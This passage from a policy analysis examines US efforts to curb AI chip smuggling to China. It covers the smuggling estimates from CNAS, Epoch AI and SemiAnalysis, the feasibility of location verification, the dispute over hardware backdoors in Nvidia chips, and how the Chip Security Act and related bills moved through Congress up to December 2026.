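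The host governments have mostly avoided a confrontation. Singapore and Thailand had promised some form of scrutiny or cooperation. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centres should comply with the US chip rules (AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)). His ministry would notify all approved projects once Washington had formally told it what the rule required, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). He also asked the United States to explain how the rule treated data-centre services to third parties (The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026)). Restrictions on those services would cost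 Malaysia the most money, because so much of its capacity serves Chinese customers.

On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim rejected limits on Chinese investment but accepted the rule for American companies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Those are the companies the rule exempts from country licences, so Anwar accepted it where it does Malaysia the least harm. He has not said what a Malaysian operator with a large Chinese tenant should do when the 90 days run out.

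## How do supporters and opponents of mandates read the same episodes?

Supporters and opponents of a chip mandate largely agree on what happened in these episodes. They disagree about how many chips smugglers have moved, whether location checks would work on a large scale, and whether foreign customers would keep buying chips that report their location. The evidence on the scale of smuggling favours the supporters, though less strongly than some of them suggest. The chip industry's public position on feasibility is hard to reconcile with software that Nvidia already gives away. The security objection has less evidence behind it so far, but a single discovery could change that.

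### The arguments

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* makes the fullest case for a mandate. Its main steps are these:

1. Smugglers divert large numbers of advanced chips to China.
2. Paperwork and occasional inspections miss much of this, and BIS has too few people to do more.
3. Companies can verify the location of chips they already sell, at modest cost.
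4. Congress should therefore require them to.

The conclusion also depends on a mandate being better than alternatives such as giving BIS more money. Supporters reply that tracking would let BIS approve more exports because it could check on them afterwards. They use the Super Micro case mainly to support the second step, since fake servers allegedly got past a count. In a March 2026 letter that cites the case, Senator Tom Cotton conceded that "no tool is foolproof" but called for more modern methods.

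Opponents make three arguments. One is that diversion is small or that the authorities already catch it, so a mandate would burden every exporter for little gain. According to Fortune, Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's buyers "monitor themselves very carefully" because they wanted to keep buying. By October 2026 the company no longer denied diversion altogether, but it called the amount that governments and the media had found "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had.

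Others argue that the controls are futile because China obtains chips anyway, is learning to make its own, and will do so faster if Americans refuse to sell. On this view, each smuggling case is a reason to sell more chips openly. Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) similarly suggests, from the Chinese side, that American pressure could speed up the move to domestic chips.

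The last argument is that a mandate would itself do harm. A compulsory feature would give attackers something to exploit, foreign buyers would suspect it of doing more than it does, and some of them would turn to Chinese suppliers. This could be true even if smuggling were enormous, so evidence about how much smuggling occurs cannot settle it.

The first two arguments are hard to reconcile, because if few chips leak, the controls are working, at least for American chips. Nvidia avoids the contradiction by pointing to China's domestic supply. Supporters have a different difficulty, since the more smuggling they claim, the more the controls seem to have failed.

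### How many chips have smugglers moved?

The most cited estimate comes from CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). It put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. Less than two years earlier, CNAS (2023) had expected the 2023 figure to be in the hundreds, or possibly the low thousands.

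The 2025 estimate comes from a simulation by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large numbers of chips directly from server makers and re-export some of them. Grunewald and Fist gave each uncertain quantity, such as the number of fronts or the size of an order, a range based where possible on press reports. They then ran the simulation many times with random values from those ranges and recorded the totals.

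As a separate check, the two searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, but they called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate their stock, and two sellers can advertise the same chips.

*Diversion and resale*, published in April 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, updated the figures. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power, because smugglers have moved on to the more powerful Blackwells.

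| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, October 2023 | 2023 | Probably hundreds of chips | Up to low thousands |
| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 chips | 211,000 to 1.09 million |
| The same, in H100-equivalents | 2024 and 2025 | About 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI combined two calculations, one of which multiplies the number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips, which gives a total of roughly 118,000 chips. The low ends give fewer than 8,000 chips and the high ends give 1.8 million, which is why the published ranges are so wide.

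The other calculation adds up known allegations, reduces the total to account for claims that may be false, and then increases it to account for undetected smuggling. The last step affects the estimate most. Epoch AI assumed that reporters and investigators detect between 10% and 80% of smuggling, with a median of 25%. Nobody knows the rate for chips, so it drew partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. At 10%, the same detected cases imply eight times as much smuggling as at 80%.

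The allegations cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 90% of which involve two companies, Super Micro (about 141,000) and Megaspeed (about 111,000). The Super Micro figure counts all $2.5 billion of servers sold to Company-1, although prosecutors have put a value on only $510 million of diverted servers. The Megaspeed figure is based on the gap between the at least 136,000 GPUs it imported and the some 86,000 that Nvidia catalogued at its sites. Huang denies that Megaspeed diverted any GPUs.

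A sceptic could reduce the total to about 60,000 by counting only the $510 million and leaving out Megaspeed. About 15,600 of those, roughly a quarter, come from the Singapore fraud case (10,000 for Aperia and 5,600 for Li Ming), in which police have not said that any servers went beyond Malaysia. Epoch AI's model allows for some of these doubts, for example by varying the value of Super Micro's diverted servers from $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion.

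Even the sceptic's count of 60,000 smuggled chips would be hard to dismiss, because it would fill nearly thirty clusters of the size DeepSeek reported using to train V3 (about 2,000 chips). Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through lawful imports or domestic production by the end of 2025. On the sceptic's count, smuggling would add about 5% to that. On the median estimate, it supplies about a third of China's total computing power, and at the top of the range more than half.

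The newest evidence is also the hardest to check. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. That is roughly a million chips if each is an H100 needing about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, or fewer if many are Blackwells.

They pointed to trade statistics in which China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending. Part of the gap has an innocent explanation, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. However, servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, about the price of an AI server. Nanos and colleagues found at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026, which would be about 220,000 chips at $400,000 per eight-chip server. But the category also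 includes ordinary servers and could include licensed H200s. SemiAnalysis sells the detailed data to subscribers, so outsiders cannot easily test the larger claim.

Taken together, the estimates make "small" a poor description of diversion. Huang himself now accepts that some chips have been diverted (Deutscher, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China*). The estimates are much less useful for showing how much diversion a mandate would stop. SemiAnalysis believes re-exports from the United States are the largest source of diverted chips. The Chip Security Act doesn't cover chips inside the United States, so it could miss many of these re-exports unless the exporters declare them.

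Some supporters have also used the numbers carelessly. ASF and GeoComply wrote that "up to" 40% of China's AI training capacity relied on smuggled chips. That figure was the top of the CNAS range for computing power acquired in 2024, which ran from 1% to 40% with a median of 10%.

### Do the leaks make the controls futile?

Export controls apparently make computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese buyers without cutting it off. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. One broker reportedly sold about 2,000 chips for $103 million, when they would have cost $50 million from the maker. Chinese buyers would have little reason to pay double if they could get all the chips they wanted.

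The futility argument is right that legal sales can replace smuggling. Demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall in July 2025, when the United States allowed H20 sales again. But legal sales also supply China with the computing power that the controls were meant to withhold. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much an American company's market share is worth compared with China's loss of computing power, which cannot be determined from any smuggling case. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, told Transformer that White House policy had shifted towards market share. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, added that location verification only makes sense while the government wants to restrict China's access.

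China also has sources of chips that no check on Nvidia's exports would affect. Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to CSIS. Such sources limit what tracking can achieve, but closing one large route is still useful.

### Is location verification feasible?

On 3 March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group for American chipmakers, came out against the bill. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the association's president, John Neuffer, rejected "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". This describes the bill's most demanding option, since audits and written attestations would also satisfy the bill. In July 2025 the association and other industry groups had asked for a full technical review before any legislation.

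When Neuffer made his statement, Nvidia had already built something close to the technology he doubted. In December 2025 it confirmed having software that could indicate which country a chip was in. According to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters report, the software would use the delay in messages between the chips and Nvidia's servers, along with the chips' existing security features. An Nvidia official compared its precision to that of other internet services.

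The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. Nvidia offers it free to data-centre owners, operators and cloud tenants. Customers install a small program on each server to send readings on power, temperature, faults and use to Nvidia's cloud. Each supported chip can also produce signed evidence, once a day or on request, that nobody has tampered with its low-level software. Nvidia markets the service as a way to keep machines running and doesn't mention smuggling in its launch article.

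Fleet Intelligence would need several changes to serve as a compliance system. It is optional, and Nvidia runs the servers, whereas CSET wanted a certified third party to run them. Signed evidence works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, although others have demonstrated signed location checks on H100s. The chip would also have to sign the timed message.

Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, gave the most direct account of Nvidia's private view to *MIT Technology Review*, which published it on 12 November 2026. He said that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's representatives replied "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't answer the magazine's requests to confirm it. As a sponsor, Foster has an obvious reason to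 remember the conversation favourably. But he designed computer chips in his earlier career as a scientist, so he is unlikely to have misunderstood a technical answer, and his account fits with the software Nvidia has since released.

Neuffer's "untested" is easier to defend than his "infeasible", because no company has published a trial covering tens of thousands of chips whose owners were trying to cheat. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that backs the bill, accepts that software location checks are easier to spoof than tamper-proof hardware would be, but argues that a large data centre would have to fake the location of thousands of chips at once. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* similarly argues that a method can be worth having if evading it is expensive. Estimates of the time needed differ because they cover different systems. A change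 to the chip's design usually takes two to three years, while one IAPS estimate puts a software rollout at as little as six months.

### China's summons and the backdoor dispute

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, meaning hidden ways for someone other than the owner to access it. The notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also said that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature. To reassure Congress, advocates in Washington had argued that tracking was feasible, and Beijing used much the same argument as evidence that the chips were unsafe.

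The regulator's notice gave no technical evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that one existed. Less than two weeks later, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had been discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work. They may have wanted to do that anyway to help Chinese chipmakers. Officials had sent the notices to companies over several weeks, so some could have predated the summons. The proposed mandate therefore gave Beijing a justification, but there is little evidence that Nvidia lost sales because of it.

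The summons still gave opponents a real example of a government acting against an American chip because of a feature the chip didn't have. Nvidia responded with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which called hardware kill switches "an open invitation for disaster" and compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. The company accepted optional software under the user's control, and later presented Fleet Intelligence that way. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* similarly grants that companies have good commercial reasons to verify location but warns that a government mandate would damage trust.

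A ping system doesn't need a kill switch, so much of Nvidia's statement is about a different technology. The Chip Security Act's clause on kill switches addresses part of the same concern, but the clause was already in a July 2025 draft, so the summons probably didn't cause it.

Opponents have better reason to worry about what might come next. In May 2025 Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to stop chips from starting up without a proper licence. The Chip Security Act contains no such rule, but in November 2026 he said he planned a separate bill to require licences to operate advanced GPUs. A chip that won't run without permission has something very like a kill switch, even if it works by withholding approval rather than sending a shutdown command. A buyer in Jakarta could reasonably ask whether tracking is a first step towards that.

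Nvidia and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy both cite the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in access for the government. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could forge the data field that gave the government access, and so keep the encryption while locking the government out. Political support soon collapsed. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy wrongly describes the flaw as letting outsiders in through the backdoor. For AI chips, the closest equivalent to the flaw Blaze found would be a way to fake a chip's location, which would embarrass the regulator without endangering honest owners.

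A flaw in a tracking feature could take several forms, with different political effects:

- If it let a smuggler fake a chip's location, Commerce could order a software update and rely on inspections in the meantime. Opponents would say that the system had never worked.
- If it exposed where chips were, companies and allied governments would complain that the mandate had created a list of targets.
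- If it let an attacker disable or take over chips, it could end support for tracking altogether, especially if hospitals or banks lost service.

The last is the least likely for a program that only signs a random number and returns it, but the program would run alongside sensitive low-level software. The same code would also be on a great many chips, whose owners might not be allowed to remove it. Such a discovery would meet most of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event, including a definable group of victims, which smuggling lacks. An organised industry lobby would also have a proposal ready, since it has been asking for a technical review since July 2025.

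It is uncertain whether buyers would leave. According to CNAS, developers had trained only two of 22 notable Chinese models on Chinese chips by early 2025, which suggests that even buyers with political reasons to avoid Nvidia preferred its products. But DeepSeek has since turned towards Huawei. Outside China, Malaysia's trade minister has asked Washington for more information about who imports chips, which suggests that the government is not alarmed by oversight. Such a government may still object to foreign software on its own servers.

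### Who stands to gain?

Nvidia earns money from every chip it sells, including those that smugglers divert. A mandate could cost it those sales and customers who dislike tracking. This financial interest is a reason to ask for evidence that buyers would leave, though it doesn't make Nvidia's security argument wrong. The Semiconductor Industry Association represents companies in a similar position.

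Some businesses would profit from a mandate. Six companies that specialise in tracking shipments of sensitive technology wrote to congressional leaders in June 2026 to support the Act. They predicted "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions", according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. GeoComply, which co-wrote a paper urging Congress to pass the bill, sells location-checking software.

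Advocacy groups have aims beyond the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund works on catastrophic risks from AI, but its case for the bill relies mostly on competition with China, Chinese human-rights abuses and American exports. Readers can judge that case by its evidence and accept it without sharing the group's other goals. The Future of Life Institute also works on the dangers of advanced AI. Its computer-security expert James Petrie has argued that the necessary keys are already in Nvidia's chips. When the site Transformer quoted him, it disclosed that the institute donates to its publisher.

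A small group of researchers also supplies much of the supporters' evidence. Grunewald, who co-wrote the 2025 estimate of smuggling, works at IAPS, which produced the low estimates of what location verification would cost. Epoch AI built part of its model on his and thanked both him and Fist for feedback, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker confirmation than it looks. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, provides a partial check by mapping active routes for restricted Nvidia chips, including purchases by universities. This different method shows that smuggling continues, but it doesn't measure how much there is.

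### What evidence should change people's minds?

A full count of Megaspeed's chips would help most in the short term. If investigators found that all 136,000 GPUs were outside China, about two-fifths of the alleged diversion in Epoch AI's table would disappear, and supporters should lower their estimates. If tens of thousands were missing, Nvidia could no longer call the known diversion insignificant.

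Opponents should concede that a mandate is feasible if a trial on several thousand chips in, say, Malaysia and Indonesia produced few false alarms and paid attackers failed to fake locations. If the attackers succeeded cheaply, supporters should prefer inspections. On trust, widespread use of Fleet Intelligence by foreign cloud companies would weaken the claim that buyers won't tolerate tracking, though it wouldn't show how they would react to a legal duty. If customers cancelled orders and openly blamed a mandate, that would be much stronger evidence for opponents than Beijing's summons is.

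Both sides most need to know what share of exported chips has gone missing, and BIS could estimate this without new technology. It would choose servers at random from sellers' records, then send inspectors to find them and switch them on. If 10 of 500 were missing, the true share would probably be between 1% and 4%. Host governments would have to let the inspectors in, and some operators would refuse. But even an incomplete survey would be a better basis for policy than a detection rate borrowed from tax evasion.

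## What has Congress done after each event?

Congress responded to most of these events with letters, hearings and bills, but by 5 December 2026 it had not enacted any chip-tracking requirement. The Chip Security Act came closest on 3 December, when Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the NDAA, the annual defence bill. The Nvidia–Megaspeed affair probably helped win his agreement, but senators had already put the Act in a draft package of amendments in July, more than three months before the affair became news.

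### The Chip Security Act's route through Congress

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Senate and House versions of the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. The House version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) started with eight sponsors, four from each party.

Huizenga first tried to attach it to a defence bill that summer. His text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), is dated 29 August and labelled "Discussion Draft". It was clearly unfinished, as the drafters had left a bracketed question about what record of exports companies would have to help maintain, and had given Commerce two years to finish an assessment but only one year to report its results. The defence bill that President Trump signed on 18 December 2025 contained no tracking requirement. The Senate Banking Committee's *ICYMI* (2025) lists the three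 national-security priorities that Scott's committee won in that law, and none concerns tracking chips.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. In June the *Chip Security Act* page on the tracker wtfvote.us still listed that vote as the latest action. On 28 June Huizenga redrafted the measure again, as an amendment to the next defence bill.

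That defence bill has been unusually hard to pass this year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the House rejected the first proposed terms of debate by 198 to 224 on 30 June. It accepted a second set by 214 to 211 on 21 July and passed the bill the next day by 216 to 212.

The better-documented route for the chip bills was through the Senate. A news item republished as Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) reported in mid-July that the manager's amendment, a package of changes offered by the senators in charge of a bill, would include the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act. But on 14 July the motion to begin debate won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 required, because Democrats objected to the Iran war and the bill's cost. Leaders withdrew the motion on 23 July, according to BillTrack50.

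The House and Senate can still negotiate a final text without a separate Senate bill, and they have been doing so. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026), an article in the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية.

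As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the text, though they could do so within days. Faisal describes the tracking measure as a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring. If that is accurate, the Act still lets the Secretary of Commerce choose among several methods.

### How the drafts changed

| Provision | Original bill, May 2025 | Defence amendment, August 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 | Defence amendment, June 2026 |
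|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanisms due | 180 days | One year | One year | One year, after a study |
| What they must establish | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted it to a destination of concern | The same |
| Main limit on the duty | Feasible techniques | Feasible technology | "To the maximum extent practicable" | Only as far as the study's recommendations support it |
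| Reports to BIS | Required on credible information | Required on credible information | Required when a check fails | Optional |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Required if appropriate | Required if the Secretary identifies any | Optional | Optional |

The bill first lost much of its force in the summer of 2025, when its deadline doubled and it began to accept audits and company certificates in place of a signal from the chip. It lost much more in June 2026, when Huizenga put a study before the requirement. Under his redraft, the Secretary of Commerce would report to Congress within 210 days of enactment, propose rules within 270 days and issue final rules within a year. If the bill became law on 20 December 2026, those deadlines would fall in mid-July, mid-September and December 2027. Commerce would have only 95 days to collect comments on the proposal and finish the rules, so it might well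 miss the last deadline.

The study could also narrow the duty to require security mechanisms, which would apply only "to the extent consistent with" the Secretary's own recommendations. The recommended mechanisms must detect smuggling effectively, but they must also be technically feasible, cost-effective and good for American technological leadership. A Secretary who disliked tracking could conclude that only yearly certificates met all the conditions, and Congress would find it hard to show that this broke the law.

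Although other changes weakened the bill, the committee's reporting rule is broader than the original. The June study also covers chips that someone has illegally "accessed", which could include some remote use.

The waiver also became harder to use. The August 2025 draft let the Secretary waive the requirements if foreign chips were undermining the Act's goals and Commerce had already issued a rule to control those chips under American export law. Under the June 2026 version, the Secretary must consult three other departments and find that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness, that they conflict with national security, and that all of Commerce's powers under the main export-control law have failed to deal with the foreign chips. The required notice to Congress also grew from a week to 30 days.

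### Did the bill gain votes by losing force?

Weakening the bill probably made it more acceptable, but the votes can't confirm this because nobody voted on the stronger version. The best evidence that opponents shaped the bill is Huizenga's statement, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's announcement of the March vote, that it had benefited from the administration's technical help and from industry feedback. Rehman blamed the longer deadlines mainly on the Semiconductor Industry Association, but described this as an assumption.

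If the changes were meant to satisfy the chip industry, they didn't work. The association came out against the bill on 3 March 2026, when Huizenga's drafts already included audits and certificates as options. The House committee probably didn't need a weaker bill either. In January it had approved, with only two votes against, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would take decisions about chip sales away from the president. Members willing to do that would probably have supported a 180-day deadline for tracking.

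The changes may have mattered more to Senate leaders. Negotiators also weakened two other bills before adding them to the defence package. They shortened the AI OVERWATCH Act's ban on Blackwell sales from two years to 18 months, and changed the MATCH Act so that companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML could still service restricted machines in China with American permission. Leaders agreed to all three bills after they had been weakened, so compromise is a natural explanation.

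### How the other chip bills fared

| Bill | Main effect | Recorded votes | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Would have put American buyers ahead of buyers in China | Senate, 77–20, as part of its defence bill in October 2025 | Dropped from the final 2025 defence law |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Would ban Blackwell-class sales to China for 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | House Foreign Affairs Committee, 42–2, January 2026 | In the defence-bill talks |
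| Remote Access Security Act | Would let BIS regulate use of controlled chips over a network | House, 369–22, January 2026 | Not law |
| MATCH Act | Would give allies 150 days to match American limits on chipmaking equipment | The same House committee approved a version | In the defence-bill talks |
| Chip Security Act | Would require checks on whether exported chips have been diverted | House Foreign Affairs Committee, 42–0, March 2026 | In the defence-bill talks |

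American Compass, a conservative think tank, lists the committee votes on the AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts in a letter urging Congress to keep both acts in the defence bill. They could still be dropped, as the GAIN AI Act was in the final negotiations even though it had passed the full Senate.

The Remote Access Security Act has the largest recorded majority of any standalone bill, but it has not been part of the three-bill package. Some of its purpose may survive in the AI OVERWATCH Act. According to Faisal, that bill now also covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres, in language that Senator Dave McCormick supports.

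### Which events led to which measures?

| Event | Next step in Congress | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek releases R1, 20 January 2025 | Cotton introduces the Chip Security Act, 8 May 2025 | 108 days | No vote until March 2026 |
| Raids in Singapore, 26 February 2025 | The same | 71 days | The same |
| ALX charges, August 2025 | Huizenga drafts a defence-bill amendment, 29 August 2025 | Under a month | No tracking requirement in that year's law |
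| Reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train abroad, November 2025 | House passes the Remote Access Security Act, January 2026 | Under two months | Not law |
| Official says DeepSeek used Blackwells, 23 February 2026 | House committee approves the Chip Security Act, 26 March 2026 | 31 days | 42–0 |
| Super Micro indictment, 19 March 2026 | The same | 7 days | The same |
| Reports on Huang and Megaspeed, from 29 October 2026 | Scott backs the three bills, 3 December 2026 | 35 days | Final text pending |

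These intervals are weak evidence of the events' effects, because almost any vote in this period would have come soon after an event. At least fourteen events occurred between January 2025 and October 2026, or about one every seven weeks, counting DeepSeek's R1, the raids, the main prosecutions and the big press investigations. The four tests (earlier scheduling, citation, changed positions and changed text) are better evidence of what each event did.

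The Super Micro case became public a week before the March 2026 vote, but it can't explain why the committee considered the bill. Advocates were already announcing on 3 March that the committee would take it up, sixteen days before prosecutors unsealed the indictment.

The Super Micro case may have widened the margin, but there is no evidence that it changed any member's mind. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, spoke of espionage, theft and diversion happening "over and over again", but neither he nor Huizenga nor John Moolenaar named Super Micro in the committee's announcement.

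The bill's text shows even less sign that the Super Micro indictment influenced it. Prosecutors had just alleged that smugglers prepared fake servers for inspectors to count, yet the committee's bill still accepted "periodic" audits and did not require inspectors to arrive unannounced or switch the machines on. The committee could have added either requirement in one sentence. The case did give supporters a vivid example, which Cotton used in a letter that month.

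The Remote Access Security Act also predates the events that seem to explain it. The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, before the main reports of Chinese companies training models in South-East Asia. When the Chip Security Act was introduced, its sponsors cited smuggling much more than DeepSeek. Huizenga's August 2025 draft followed the defence bill's calendar as much as the ALX charges.

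The AI OVERWATCH Act has a clearer cause, though that cause was a presidential decision rather than a revelation. In December 2025, Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 to China. Mast introduced the bill that month, and his committee approved it about six weeks after the announcement. The bill would give Congress time to block such decisions. Many members were apparently more alarmed by the sales Trump was willing to allow than by smuggling.

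The evidence of an effect is strongest for the Megaspeed affair. The package already existed in July, so the affair did not create it, but people with power over the package cited the affair or changed their public position during it. On 12 November, the day Huang resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a "developing consensus" for limiting chip exports to China, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). After Nvidia reinstated Huang, several lawmakers said his return made tighter controls more urgent, according to VoteWiser's *Jensen Huang faces Senate hearing as both parties attack his return*.

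Scott's move is the most important. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as saying that he had signalled support "for the first time". He approved the package shortly before opening the hearing with Huang. He may have been undecided before then rather than opposed, but his approval still mattered more than another speech from a long-standing supporter. Whether the affair changed the text of the legislation won't be clear until the final bill, though the shorter Blackwell ban dates from July and did not result from it.

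### What stood between attention and law?

Committee control was the most practical obstacle. Export controls belong to the Banking Committee in the Senate and the Foreign Affairs Committee in the House. The defence bill belongs to the armed services committees, which normally want another committee's consent before including measures on its subjects. A unanimous vote in the House committee therefore did not secure Scott's agreement. Supporters also still had to persuade House leaders. On 27 August 2026, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, the lobbying arm of a conservative think tank, were still writing to Johnson and his deputy to demand the three bills, according to Semafor.

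Semafor also reported that the bills faced White House opposition, though in July the administration had not stated a public position. Its attitude to chip tracking alone is less clear, because its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location verification and its officials helped word Huizenga's bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act is a more obvious reason for the opposition. Joining the package gave the Chip Security Act a faster route to a vote but also exposed it to objections to a much more confrontational bill.

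Those objections are partly about bargaining with China. Trump can offer Beijing access to chips, or threaten to withdraw it, only while he controls the licences. The administration has used that freedom often, as its reversals over the H20 show. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats held a news conference to press him on chip exports when he met President Xi Jinping in September 2026. A ban written into law would remove some of his offers, but tracking would limit him much less because it doesn't forbid any sale.

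Beijing objects to the whole package. In July, a Chinese embassy spokesman warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Such complaints may make the administration more cautious before a summit, but members of Congress who want to look tough on China have little reason to heed them.

Industry lobbying has the clearest record of success. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied against the GAIN AI Act with White House backing, and negotiators removed it. At the December 2026 hearing, Senator Jim Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill. The $5 million figure is Banks's own. The industry also opposed all three bills in the current package.

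Companies argue that tracking would be a burden, and the official cost estimate covers only part of it. CBO found that the Chip Security Act's mandates on private companies would cost less than $214 million a year, the threshold in the law on such mandates. But it counted only the cost of supplying information to Commerce. It left out the cost of security mechanisms on licensed exports because companies have no right to a licence, so new conditions on one don't count as a mandate. CBO also expected Commerce to refuse more licences under the Act, which could affect Nvidia more than the cost of supplying information.

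Some opponents want to keep chip measures out of the defence bill. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argued in mid-November for protecting American technology without harming the chip industry. This position is convenient for members who dislike the chip bills, because they can vote to leave them out without voting against tracking.

Disputes unrelated to chips also caused delay. Elizabeth Warren supports all three measures, but her party blocked debate on the Senate defence bill that was due to include them. House Republicans attached a bill on voter eligibility to their version, which gave Democrats another reason to vote against it. Even a large majority for chip controls may not be enough to pass them if its members disagree about the rest of the bill.

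### Licence rules instead of features

The executive branch acted faster than Congress, but it did so through licences. It restricted the H20 after DeepSeek's releases, set conditions on H200 sales in January 2026 and issued the November 2026 rule after the Megaspeed reports. None of these measures required chips to report their location.

BIS probably doesn't need a new law to require location checks on chips that already need a licence, since it can attach conditions to licences and did so for the H200. So far it has preferred licence rules to a location system, partly because they are more convenient. BIS can write a licence rule under existing law, apply it to chips already on sale and loosen it later, whereas a location system needs software, servers and staff to follow up alarms. A licence also keeps the decision with the administration. The Chip Security Act's main effect would be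 to force Commerce to choose some kind of check after export, even if the department would rather not.

Nvidia has moved further towards tracking than BIS has. On 30 November it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt its previously optional Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track processors for US government audits, according to Faisal. The announcement came three days before Huang's public hearing, so Nvidia may have hoped to make a legal mandate look unnecessary. But Nvidia can drop a requirement in its own contracts, unlike one in a statute.

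### The chances of passage

Brendan Steinhauser put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65%. His forecast assumed a trade in which Trump got Huang back at Nvidia and lawmakers got more control over chips. Steinhauser is an advocate, and Marketplace doesn't explain how he arrived at the number. Marketplace published the forecast on 3 December, before Huang's hearing that day, so Steinhauser may not have known that Scott had agreed.

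If the reports of that agreement are right, 65% now looks somewhat low. Last year's final bill left out the GAIN AI Act, which only one chamber had passed, but leaders of both chambers have reportedly accepted this year's measures. Darrell West reasonably expected Trump to sign the bill, but that is not certain. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress needed two-thirds of each chamber to override him. The House passed its own version this July by only four votes, although final compromises usually attract more support.

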